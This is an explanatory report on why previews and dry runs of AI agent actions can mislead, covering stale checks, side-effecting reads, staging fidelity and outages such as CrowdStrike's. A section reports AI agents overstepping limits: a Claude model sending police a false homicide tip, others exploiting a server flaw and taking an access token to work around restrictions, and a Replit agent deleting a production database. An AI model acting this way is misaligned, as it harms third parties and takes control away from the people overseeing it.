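(Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused the other requests.) The first column is a little unfair to the models, since they could have found only 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases, and Sonnet in 9. The three stronger models almost always stopped when they received a notice to stop, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked for changes without one.

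A more careful model doesn't help if the surrounding program never calls it. In LangChain, a widely used agent framework, the approval step shows a person the proposed call and executes it once they agree, without reading the system's state again. In 23 runs, Santos-Grueiro changed the facts while the calls awaited approval, and all 28 pending writes still went through.

### TOCTOU-Bench

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench, the first benchmark of this fault in agents. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. They dropped tasks about a different kind of attack and tasks with only one tool call, which left 66. They examined the reference solution to each by hand and labelled 56 tasks vulnerable, because an early call read something that a later call assumed hadn't changed.

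This measures opportunities for the agent to go wrong. Lilienthal and Hong didn't change any data during the runs to see whether it would, and the failure rate would depend on how often the data changes. They used GPT-4o, which is old now, but the labels come from the tasks themselves, so a newer model would face the same gaps.

They then tried three defences.

- *Prompt rewriting.* A model rewrites the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suspect that the requests were already too explicit to leave the planner much choice.
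- *Monitoring.* GPT-4o reads the descriptions of the tools and labels pairs that could form a risky check and use. A program watches for those pairs and halts the agent when one comes up. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- *Fused tools.* The program replaces a risky pair with one tool that does both steps. In the Slack environment, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

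With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is oddly low, since the researchers had checked the plans by hand and found 55 of 66 vulnerable. It probably counts only the runs that the monitor flagged, because catching 14% of 56 vulnerable tasks gives about 8 of 66, or 12%. If so, both figures leave out most of the risk.

The fused tools are the most successful of the three, but a short gap between two calls doesn't always mean the decision is based on current data. In one logged run, the agent read an employee's blog and used it to write a company web page. The model had already written the text when the program substituted a tool that fetches a page and posts one. Fetching the blog again at that point helps only if something compares the new version with the one the model used.

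### Screens that change before the click

Jiang and colleagues changed the environment while agents were working. They tested ten open-source agents on their benchmark, DynWeb, which has nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket if the price was at most $600. The page displayed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked.

All ten agents failed whenever a price or other value changed, or a one-time code expired. When only the layout changed, for example because a pop-up appeared over a link, three did fine. These three addressed their clicks to a page element instead of to screen coordinates. A click addressed to the Buy button still reaches it after it moves, but if the price has also changed, the purchase goes through at the new price. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Android agents, found every tested agent vulnerable and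 attributes this more to the delay between looking and acting than to faults in particular agents.

An agent can choose the correct action and still fail because the screen changes before the action arrives. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) had an agent using the model Qwen3.8-27B click a moving balloon under three conditions. When the screen waited for the agent, it succeeded every time. When the screen kept moving, it failed every time, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline. In the third condition, the agent saw the same moving pictures, but the task accepted a click that was right for the first picture. The agent again succeeded every time, so its earlier failures came from out-of-date clicks rather than from confusion about the moving screen.

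A preview in a frozen copy of a system resembles the condition in which the screen stays the same until the agent acts. Success in such a preview is good evidence that the agent can do the task, but much weaker evidence that it can do so while the system is changing.

### An outage and a theft

A stale check can contribute to a costly failure even when no AI or attacker is involved. Late on 19 October 2025, Amazon's database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains the service's entries in DNS, the directory that turns internet names into numerical addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a plan listing the right addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently. Before it starts applying a plan, an Enactor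 checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

1. The first Enactor made this check, which passed, and began to update one entry after another. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached the main entry for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. By then its check was long out of date.
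4. The second Enactor had started a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the entry lost all its addresses.

Customers couldn't make new connections to DynamoDB for almost three hours, and other Amazon services had problems until the following afternoon. Engineers had to repair the empty entry by hand because the automation couldn't.

Each Enactor update was a transaction, which took effect completely or not at all, so two Enactors couldn't leave an entry half changed. But each Enactor checked its plan's freshness only once, at the start, outside these transactions. If each update had also checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, the old plan would have failed at step 3. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and promised to fix the fault before turning it on again.

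In a 2025 cryptocurrency theft, an attacker deliberately changed the system between preview and commit. Many digital wallets simulate a transaction and show the likely result before the user signs. ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a victim who visited a fraudulent website that offered a small payment. The wallet's preview correctly showed a tiny gain. The attacker then changed the state of the program that the transaction would call, and the victim signed about 30 seconds later. The transaction emptied the wallet of 143.45 ether, worth about $460,000. SC Media's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* gives the same account.

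ScamSniffer recommends that wallets refresh the preview before important operations, display its age and warn the user when it is old. That would help, but an attacker can still make the change after the last refresh. A limit inside the transaction, such as "fail if my balance drops", would be safer because the system would test it at commit.

### Locks and conditional writes

The most direct way to keep a preview accurate is to lock the records so that nobody else can change them until the agent finishes. Databases often do this, but normally for milliseconds. If the agent locked 50 accounts for 40 minutes, returning customers could be unable to use them.

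Locks also work badly when several agents share a system. Lyu and colleagues compared methods on ten sets of tasks in which agents competed for the same data. With locks, the agents often deadlocked, each waiting for another (0.81 deadlocks per trial), and working in parallel was only 1.04 times as fast as working one after another.

A **conditional write** lets others make changes but refuses the commit if they have. Each record has a version number that goes up with every change. The preview notes the number, and the write goes through only if it is still the same. In SQL, the standard language for databases, closing account 20817 might look like this:

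```sql
UPDATE accounts SET status = 'closed', version = 8
WHERE id = 20817 AND version = 7;
```

If the account has changed since the preview, its version is no longer 7 and the command does nothing. The database compares and writes in one indivisible step, so the account can't change between the two. Many web services offer the same check through a request header called If-Match.

The drawback is that an interest payment raises the version number just as a sign-in does. If the rule rejected the whole batch whenever any of the 50 accounts had changed, the batch would go through only 1.6% of the time. Each rejection would mean a new list and another 40-minute wait, so closing the accounts would take about 65 attempts, or 43 hours. It's much better to apply the condition to each account separately, so that about 46 close and four go back to the manager.

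Agents that start again after every conflict have the same trouble. When Lyu and colleagues tested this approach, agents running in parallel were slower than agents running one after another, and used 83% more tokens. Their system, CoAgent, tells an agent what has changed and lets it decide whether the change matters and which steps to redo. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in sequence, and a cheap model misjudged whether a change mattered in only 5% of trials. But CoAgent relies on that judgement and on being able to undo some actions.

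Terraform, the infrastructure tool, applies a version check to whole plans. An operator can save a plan, have someone review it and then apply that exact plan. Terraform keeps a numbered record of the infrastructure it manages, and if the number has gone up since the operator saved the plan, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. This catches changes made by other Terraform runs, but if an engineer changes a server by hand through the cloud provider's website, the record stays the same and Terraform may accept the old plan.

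### Rechecks and expiry

Many systems, including most web pages, have no conditional write. The next best option is to check for changes just before acting. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that records changes to a page while the model is reasoning and cancels the action if it finds any. Their test agent failed in all 14 cases without the monitor, even when the prompt warned it about page changes, and in none with it. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It also cancels actions over harmless changes such as a refreshed advert, so it would probably be annoying on a site that changes often.

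About 0.13 seconds remained between the recheck and the click, which hardly matters for accidental changes. If the agent rechecked each of the 50 accounts 0.13 seconds before closing it, the chance of any change in those gaps would be about 0.02%, compared with 98% for the 40-minute approval. Jiang and colleagues also tried to make a change during the gap deliberately and succeeded two or three times in 1,000 attempts. They had to guess when the model would finish reasoning, and someone who could observe the recheck would presumably succeed more often. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, which placed a change exactly between a separate recheck and the write, the recheck failed every time.

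If the recheck finds a change, starting over isn't always the best response. In one of Chen and Wang's tests, a balloon moved slowly enough for the original click to hit it every time. When they restarted the model on a newer picture, the extra reasoning took so long that every click missed. Updating only the coordinates, without consulting the model again, worked at this speed and at higher ones. New coordinates couldn't help in another task, where a trading signal reversed and the action itself became wrong.

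Updating an approved action has another drawback, since the result is no longer quite what the person approved. Moving a click by a few pixels to follow the same button is harmless, but a new amount or recipient should go back to the person for approval.

An approval can also have an expiry time. Shraga and colleagues set this time according to how far the system is from its limit and how quickly it has been moving:

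$$\text{lifetime} \approx \frac{\text{distance to the limit}}{\text{recent average change per step}}$$

A network might be allowed to lose up to 10% of its data packets. If it is losing 4% now, and that figure has recently moved by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts about six steps. With this rule, the rate of expired approvals fell from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. Some of the improvement may come from blocking more actions in general, though performance didn't suffer in the one system examined closely for this.

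The rule suits quantities that change gradually. A dormant customer's sign-in is a sudden event, so there is no way to measure how close any of the 50 accounts is to one. A fixed deadline would still limit the risk, but not by much unless it was short.

### Facts that nobody rechecks

These defences protect only the facts they cover, and a decision often depends on others. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release with the owner's approval. The owner then withdraws the approval, but the software and its destination stay the same. An If-Match check confirms that the destination hasn't changed, and the release goes ahead against the owner's wishes. In the experiment, this happened in all 15 runs that relied on If-Match.

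Adding a check on the approval may not be enough. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and the owner issues approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still active. If a program checks separately whether any approval is active and whether any approval exists for version 8, both checks pass, the first because of approval 3 and the second because of approval 4, even though no active approval covers version 8. The same approval must be active and cover the current version at the moment of the write.

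A check before commit can also miss something that was added after the preview. Lyu and colleagues recorded two agents working on a cluster of servers where several services were running a faulty version of their software. The first agent listed the affected services and set out to repair them. The second then created a trial copy of one service before it had been repaired, so the copy ran the faulty version too. The first agent repaired everything on its list and finished. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still faulty. Checking the version of each listed service before repairing it would have found nothing wrong, because those services hadn't changed and the trial copy wasn't on the list.

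The thorough solution is to record everything a decision depended on and check all of it at commit. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) describes such a system for business approvals. In its example, an insurer's agent may approve claims below $5,000 by itself, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the claim to $7,200. The system has recorded the amount, the threshold, the evidence and the agent's authority as inputs to the approval, so a change in any of them cancels it and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. Changing the amount back wouldn't restore the old approval. In a scripted test of 42 cases, the system caught all 15 approvals that had become invalid, although one payment had already gone out. The test compared it with a system that never rechecked anything, so the result mostly confirms that the design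 works as intended.

EffectMatch, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose for comparing approved changes with actual ones, also ties an approval to the circumstances in which someone gave it. If a company approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor, the approval lapses even though the invoice hasn't changed. Each approval works only once, so a retry can't pay the invoice twice.

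Both designs require someone to say which facts matter. This is fairly easy when the decision follows a written rule. If "dormant" means no sign-in, order or payment in the past year, the database can test that in the same step that closes the account, and an interest payment won't block the closure. It's much harder if a model reads 50 account histories and picks the customers who seem unlikely to return, because its choice could depend on anything it read.

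## Making the preview can change the live system

An agent can change accounts just by reading their histories. Suppose it previews which dormant accounts to close, and the company's system updates a "last active" date whenever anyone opens a record. The preview correctly lists 50 dormant accounts, but opening their records changes each date to today, so a rerun finds nothing to close.

No error message appears. The old dates are gone, so the same rule won't find these accounts again for another year, and the preview's list may be the only remaining record of which ones were dormant.

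The defences against stale state don't help much here. A replay would close the right accounts because it uses the account numbers, but if it first rechecked each date, it would reject all 50. To the manager, it would look as if 50 customers had come back in 40 minutes. Shortening the gap or refreshing the preview doesn't help either, because every preview opens the records and causes the change again.

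A script on a Linux computer can similarly prevent old temporary files from being deleted just by opening each one to check whether it is worth keeping. systemd-tmpfiles, the program that deletes these files, by default keeps any file that has been read recently, according to its manual.

### "Read-only" is a promise

Web requests show what "read-only" does and doesn't guarantee. Every request under HTTP, the rules that browsers and servers use to communicate, names a method. GET asks for something, such as a page, and POST usually submits data. RFC 9110, published in June 2022, now defines these methods for all versions of HTTP (*RFC 9110 Internet Standard*).

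RFC 9110 calls an HTTP method safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only". The client, which is the program making the request, doesn't ask for or expect any change on the server. Reasonable use of the method also shouldn't cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe by this definition.

The definition covers only what the client asks for. RFC 9110 explicitly allows a server to respond to a safe request with behaviour that is harmful or not read-only, because the client didn't request that behaviour and so isn't accountable for it. One of its examples is a click on an advert, which is a safe request even though it often charges the advertiser. The 1996 version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, already stated that nobody can ensure a GET has no side effects on the server. In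 a 2009 discussion among people revising the standard, Nordstrom wrote that GET requests shouldn't have side effects "but often have anyway".

This settles who is to blame, but someone relying on a preview needs to know whether anything changed, and they can't learn that from the request. `GET /accounts/20817` is the same text whether or not the server updates the "last active" date, so calling it read-only means trusting whoever built the server.

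Other software also relies on methods being declared safe. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that maintains internet standards, proposes a new method for searches. The draft declares the method safe and idempotent (sending the request twice has the same intended effect as sending it once) so that programs can store the results and retry requests automatically. If a server doesn't behave as declared, a retry may repeat an effect that nobody asked for.

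### Reads that act or use something up

In May 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked. That month, Jason Fried of the software company 37signals wrote on its blog that a few customers had reported pages disappearing from Backpack, the company's online organiser. The staff couldn't explain this until they watched the accelerator "click" the delete links. Backpack's "Are you sure?" boxes didn't prevent the deletions, because the accelerator fetched the links without running the code that displayed the boxes.

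Under RFC 9110, this would be the site owner's fault. If a link's address selects an action such as deletion, the owner must make sure that a GET request can't trigger it. But the users still lost their pages. An agent that explores a site by fetching every link, perhaps to work out what it could do there, carries the same risk as the accelerator did.

Some links work only once, so opening one to check it uses it up. Supabase, which provides databases and sign-in services for apps, warns in its guide to email templates that some mail security products, including Microsoft's Safe Links, open the links in incoming messages to check them. If a message contains a single-use sign-in link, the scan uses it up, and the user gets an error saying the link is invalid or has expired. Supabase suggests sending a code for the user to type in, or a link to a page with a button the user must press. An agent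 that previews a password reset by following the emailed link would break the reset in the same way.

A milder problem is that a preview can use up a quota the live run needs. GitHub, which hosts software projects, documents a usual limit of 5,000 requests an hour for a signed-in user of its main programming interface, and reads count. Suppose an agent reads 3,000 bug reports in a preview and starts the live run ten minutes later. The live run needs at least 3,000 requests but has only 2,000 left, so it will fail partway through, possibly after changing some of the reports, even though the plan was sound and the preview succeeded.

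### Dry runs that execute something

A preview command can also have side effects, because a program sometimes has to run part of an operation to find out what the operation would do.

The database PostgreSQL has a command, `EXPLAIN`, that shows how the database would carry out another command. By itself, it gives estimates, such as roughly how many rows the command would find, and executes nothing. With the option `ANALYZE`, it gives measured times and row counts, and it gets them by executing the command. PostgreSQL's manual warns about this and recommends wrapping any command that changes data in a transaction and then undoing it:

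```sql
BEGIN;
EXPLAIN ANALYZE UPDATE accounts SET status = 'closed'
WHERE last_active < now() - interval '1 year';
ROLLBACK;
```

Without the first and last lines, this command would close every dormant account. Because `EXPLAIN` alone is harmless, an agent could easily add `ANALYZE` to get a more accurate count.

Even `ROLLBACK` doesn't undo everything. PostgreSQL numbers new records with counters called sequences, and according to its manual, a number stays used even if the transaction that took it is rolled back. This is by design, so that a transaction doesn't have to wait to see whether the one before it will return its number. Suppose that closing an account creates a final statement with the next number in a sequence. A rehearsal of 50 closures takes numbers 10,001 to 10,050, and the rollback deletes the statements but doesn't reset the counter. The live run starts at 10,051, so if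 the preview listed statement numbers, all 50 were wrong. Most companies wouldn't care about the gap, but an auditor who expects an unbroken series will ask about the missing statements.

Terraform's plan command, the dry run described earlier, reads the real infrastructure and can also run other programs. A configuration may include an "external data source", a program that Terraform runs to look up a value. Terraform normally runs it while making the plan, because the plan depends on the value. HashiCorp's documentation says that the program should have no observable side effects and that Terraform will rerun it whenever it refreshes its information, but Terraform doesn't check for side effects. If the program reserves an internet address each time it runs, each plan reserves another one. This is also a security risk, because a reviewer who runs a plan to decide whether to trust a stranger's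 proposed configuration may execute the stranger's program in the process.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has stricter safeguards. Organisations can add their own checks through webhooks, outside programs that receive each proposed change and can approve, alter or reject it. A Kubernetes dry run goes through every stage of a request except saving the result, so it calls the webhooks too. Each webhook's configuration therefore has to declare its side effects. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a webhook can declare that it has none, or that it has none during dry runs because it detects them and suppresses its side effects. If a webhook declares neither, Kubernetes rejects the dry run to avoid side effects.

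The refusal is a sensible default, but it depends on whoever configured the webhook to declare its side effects correctly. If a webhook opens a support ticket for every change and its configuration wrongly declares no side effects, each dry run will open a ticket for a change that didn't happen.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Whole trial runs can also affect live systems. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several things that Claude models had done on real websites. These incidents are separate from the more serious break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers. The runs were tests of the models rather than previews of a particular job, but they relied on the same assumption that a trial would not affect the outside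 world.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

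The instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms. A false tip deletes nothing and costs nothing to send, so a list like that could easily miss it. The form was real, and nothing stopped the model from submitting it. Anthropic thinks the model was probably just producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That seems plausible, and it means the test could have a harmful effect without any bad intent from the model.

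The consequences were small. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. That was lucky, since nothing in the test made it likely. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic began in July by reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests, in which internet access should have been off. It later widened the review to other runs that could have reached the internet, including tests with access deliberately switched on so that Claude could be graded on real-world tasks. The police-tip test was presumably one of these, which would help to explain the delay, because the review started with runs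 where any internet contact was a sign of trouble. Most accounts say that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, but a note in Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Other cases involved more effort by the model. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, and used a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. In a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. The second case may have involved only reading and left the data unchanged, but the agency would still have lost the fee.

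Anthropic says most of the behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Rijo points out that Anthropic's report doesn't include the number of incidents found, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs that went wrong. The cases are good evidence that trial runs can affect real systems, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

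Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. It built new tooling that blocked every case in the report in tests. This is encouraging, but new cases are harder to block than known ones.

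### What blocking the effects takes away

A preview can be made unable to affect anything, but each way of doing this also removes information that the preview might need.

**Recorded responses** let the agent work from stored copies of earlier answers, so nothing reaches the live system. This works well for repeated previews of the same job, but somebody has to make the recording first. If they do it by opening all the accounts, the dates change then. The recording also covers only the questions asked while making it. If the agent checks for subscriptions this time and nobody recorded them, it gets no answer.

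**Read-only credentials** stop the agent from writing, but the system may still write on its own behalf. In the dormant accounts example, the company's application uses its own database access to change the date whenever someone opens a record. The company could instead give the agent a read-only login to the database, which would leave the dates unchanged. But the agent would then see raw tables and might miss information that only the application displays, such as a warning about a pending refund fetched from the payment provider. PostgreSQL's read-only mode would also block the `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` command above, leaving the agent with only an estimate of how many accounts would close.

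A filter that lets through only GET requests is a cruder version of the same idea. It would have let through Backpack's delete links, which used GET, and it would block many harmless searches, because websites often use POST for searches with a lot of input. The proposed QUERY method would help with the blocked searches, but only on sites that adopt it.

**Cutting off the network** stops a preview from affecting outside systems, but it also stops the preview from getting new information from them. Anthropic's suspension of internet access is an example. Some of the affected tests had access so that they could measure how Claude handles real websites, which they can't do while it is off.

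A better compromise, where possible, is to allow the reading and block the last step. If the surrounding program had held the police form just before submission, a reviewer could have read the whole false tip and the police would have received nothing. The preview would have lacked only the site's reply. The program has to enforce this because the model may not stop by itself. Fortune mentions another case in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

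The program also needs a way to recognise the last step. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that can block an action before the tool call runs, but it looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. A model that fills in a form on a website the test sent it to doesn't obviously fit that description. Clearer instructions would help somewhat. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the tests had clearly stated the targets, permitted actions and network limits. But it also notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

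Blocking the last step doesn't prevent the change when the read itself causes it. The system needs a way to read data without changing anything, which email has had for decades. Under IMAP, the standard that mail programs use to read messages on a server, an ordinary fetch of a message's text marks it as read, but a variant called "peek" doesn't. The company could add something similar for accounts, or define "dormant" by sign-ins, orders and payments, none of which an agent creates by opening a record.

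If the company can't change the system, the agent can open one account first, and someone can check the date through a report that doesn't open the record. If the date has changed, the company has lost one date instead of 50. This only catches effects that someone thinks to look for. Checking the date won't reveal, for example, that the agent has used up half its quota.

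## Sandboxes and staging copies that respond differently

An agent working on a copy of a system can open, edit and delete anything in it without affecting the original. But the preview shows how the copy responds, and the original may respond differently during the live run.

Suppose the company with the dormant accounts keeps a staging copy of its account system. The agent closes all 50 accounts there without an error, and the manager approves the live run. In production, each closure also sends a request to the billing service, which issues a final invoice. The staging copy has no billing connection, so that tests don't bill real customers, and the software skips the request when the connection is missing. The preview therefore doesn't show the 50 final invoices, and the company may first learn of them from a customer.

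### Fidelity by layer

Fidelity is how closely a preview environment's responses match the live environment's. A copy can match production exactly in one respect and not at all in another, so it helps to consider each layer separately.

| Layer | A difference that would matter for the dormant accounts |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Staging runs an older version that accepts the status "closed", while production now expects "terminated". |
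| Permissions | The agent's staging login can close any account, while its production login can't close business accounts. |
| Current state | Staging dates from last month and lacks four weeks of sign-ins. |
| Data volume and content | Staging has 1,000 invented accounts, none with a blank country field. |
| Timing | The search is instant in staging, but in production it times out and returns half the accounts. |
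| Connected services | Staging has no billing connection. |

When syntax or permissions differ, production usually rejects the request and returns an error to the agent. This can leave a job half finished, but somebody can find out. Differences in the other layers are more dangerous because every step of the live run can succeed and still do something the preview didn't show. For example, all 50 closures return success in both environments, with or without the invoices.

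A low-fidelity environment can also change what the agent does. If a sandbox has no network access, a command to download a software library fails, and the agent may write its own replacement. In a live run with network access, the download works and the agent uses the library, so the live run never produces the code that the reviewer approved.

How closely a staging copy needs to match the live system depends on the job. A copy without billing is fine for previewing a change to customers' display names. But people often don't know beforehand which parts of the system a job will touch.

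### What infrastructure dry runs check

The documentation for server setup tools describes their dry runs in detail, including their limits. Kubernetes has two kinds of dry run, which differ mainly in where the checking happens.

A client-side dry run runs on the operator's own computer. According to Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019), it doesn't contact the server, so it skips the server's validation and any checks the organisation has added. For example, only the server validates the names of custom resources, so a local dry run can't catch an invalid name. It also can't show what the server would add to the request, such as default values, or how it would merge the request with existing settings.

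A server-side dry run, described earlier, does everything except save the result. Kubernetes' *API Overview* says the response will be "as close as possible to a non-dry-run response" but warns users not to rely on certain generated values, including random names, timestamps and the network addresses that the server assigns to services. If an agent previewed a new service and copied its address into another configuration file, the address would probably be wrong.

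The dry run also stops before Kubernetes saves the request. In a live run, Kubernetes saves it, and other components then start the programs it describes. A server-side dry run can therefore accept a request with a typo in a program's name, because the typo causes an error only when a machine tries to download the program.

Terraform's plan command reflects current state well because it reads the real infrastructure. But HashiCorp warns that other changes made after a plan is run "might cause the final effect of a configuration change to be different", and tells users to recheck the final plan. Plans are a weaker check on permissions. Planning usually needs only read access, so a plan can look fine even if the operator's credentials don't allow the changes.

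CloudFormation, AWS's own tool for the same job, manages resources in groups called stacks. Its preview, the change set, lists what an update would add, modify or delete. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that change sets "don't guarantee that CloudFormation will successfully update a stack". An update can still fail because of conditions at run time.

AWS has been adding checks so that more of these failures show up in the preview. In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced automatic validation of change sets, which covered three common causes of failure. AWS's *Validate stack deployments* now lists six checks. Two of them, for invalid properties and name conflicts, stop the process if they fail. The other four only produce warnings, for example that the update would exceed a quota or delete a storage bucket that still contains files. The bucket check doesn't look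 for access rules that could also prevent deletion, and validation doesn't support custom resources or more than a hundred other resource types.

Classmethod's *CloudFormation Now Supports Early Validation That Detects Issues Such as Resource Conflicts* describes testing a change set that would create a user account with a name already in use. The change set passed validation, but the live update failed because the account existed. The same validation did work for storage buckets. AWS may have fixed this since, but an operator who sees "passed" still can't tell whether CloudFormation checked a resource and found no conflict or didn't check it.

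| Preview | Syntax | Permissions | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, client-side | Partly | No | No |
| Kubernetes, server-side | Yes | Yes, as for the real request | Yes, for the stored object |
| Terraform plan | Yes | Mostly read access only | Yes, for the objects it manages |
| CloudFormation change set | Yes, for supported types | Not among the six checks | Partly: the stack, some name conflicts, quotas and leftover files |

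The four don't test how the system will behave with production data and traffic, or how connected services will respond. That's reasonable for a command that finishes in seconds, but it means a clean result predicts only what will happen in the top half of the layers.

A preview that is closer to the live run can also need more dangerous permissions. Kubernetes requires the same authorisation for a server-side dry run as for the real request, so an agent that can preview a deletion this way can also carry it out. Limiting an agent to previews therefore requires another barrier, such as a wrapper program that adds the dry-run setting to every request. AWS's extra checks are less risky because they mostly need permission to read quotas and list files.

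### CrowdStrike and Google Cloud: tests that missed the fatal input

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains in unusual detail how a change can pass many checks and still fail, although the incident did not involve AI agents.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs deep inside Windows, watches for attacks and receives new detection rules in small data files. In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every rule of that type had a wildcard in field 21, which matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value in field 21. The sensor tried to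 read a 21st value from a list of 20 and crashed the computer.

CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule in several ways:

- *Automated tests.* Twelve test cases passed, but the developers had chosen the data by hand and put a wildcard in field 21 every time.
- *A stress test.* This used a rule designed to match any possible value, so it couldn't reveal the fault either.
- *Earlier releases.* Several rules of the same type had worked on customers' computers, all with the wildcard.
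- *A validator.* This program checked the new rules against the written definition of the rule type. The definition listed 21 inputs, so a rule that used the 21st looked valid.

The previews that ran in the real sensor used older or artificial rules. The new rules seem to have gone only through the validator, which compared them with an incorrect description of the sensor. The previews differed from the live run in data content, and the validator failed in a way that a client-side dry run also can. More copies of the test environment wouldn't have helped if they all used the same wildcard.

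Running the new file on a single test computer would probably have revealed the crash quickly, because the sensor applied the rule at the next relevant message from Windows. CrowdStrike has since added tests for every new rule and now releases rules in stages. It also corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

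The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 had a similar cause, though Google had released the faulty code gradually. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report. The fault was in Service Control, which checks whether requests to Google's cloud services are authorised and within quota.

1. On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and released them region by region. The new code needed a certain kind of policy change to trigger it, and none occurred during the rollout, so the faulty part never ran.
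2. On 12 June, somebody added a policy that contained unintended blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds.
3. Service Control read the policy in every region, ran the faulty code and crashed. It restarted and crashed again.

A regional rollout takes place on live systems, so it isn't strictly a preview, but it has the same purpose, and here it was falsely reassuring in the same way. Two weeks of normal operation were evidence only that the new version worked when the new checks didn't run. As with CrowdStrike, the data content was missing from the test. As far as the report shows, the policy itself had no preview, because the system treated it as data that every region needed immediately.

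Google writes that if a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, had protected the change, "the issue would have been caught in staging". This is true if the flag had still been limited to internal projects when the policy with blank fields arrived. But after two weeks without problems, Google might well have turned the feature on everywhere. To find the fault before that, someone would have had to test a policy with blank fields in staging, and nobody had meant to create blank fields.

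The recovery also depended on how many programs restarted at once. Engineers had an off switch for the new checks and finished rolling it out within 40 minutes. But in the large us-central1 region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. A staging copy with only a few restarting programs would probably have recovered without trouble.

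Google's AI services had a comparable failure on 27 February 2026. Google Cloud attributes a two-hour disruption of its Gemini models to a configuration change in their shared safety filter. The change caused failures for "some specific requests", and those failures reduced the filter's capacity, which led to errors for other customers. An agent that runs on Gemini depends on the model as a connected service, and a preview from the day before would have shown nothing wrong.

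### Replit and PocketOS: development work that reached production

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a software hosting company. He complained that the agent deleted the entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything (The Stack). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible" (NDTV).

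The deletion was possible because Replit did not yet separate development and production databases automatically. The agent used live data for development, so none of the six layers differed, but the live data was not isolated from the agent's changes and the deletion had no preview. SaaStr adds that Replit had no planning-only mode, so users couldn't discuss a change with the agent without risking that it would modify the live application.

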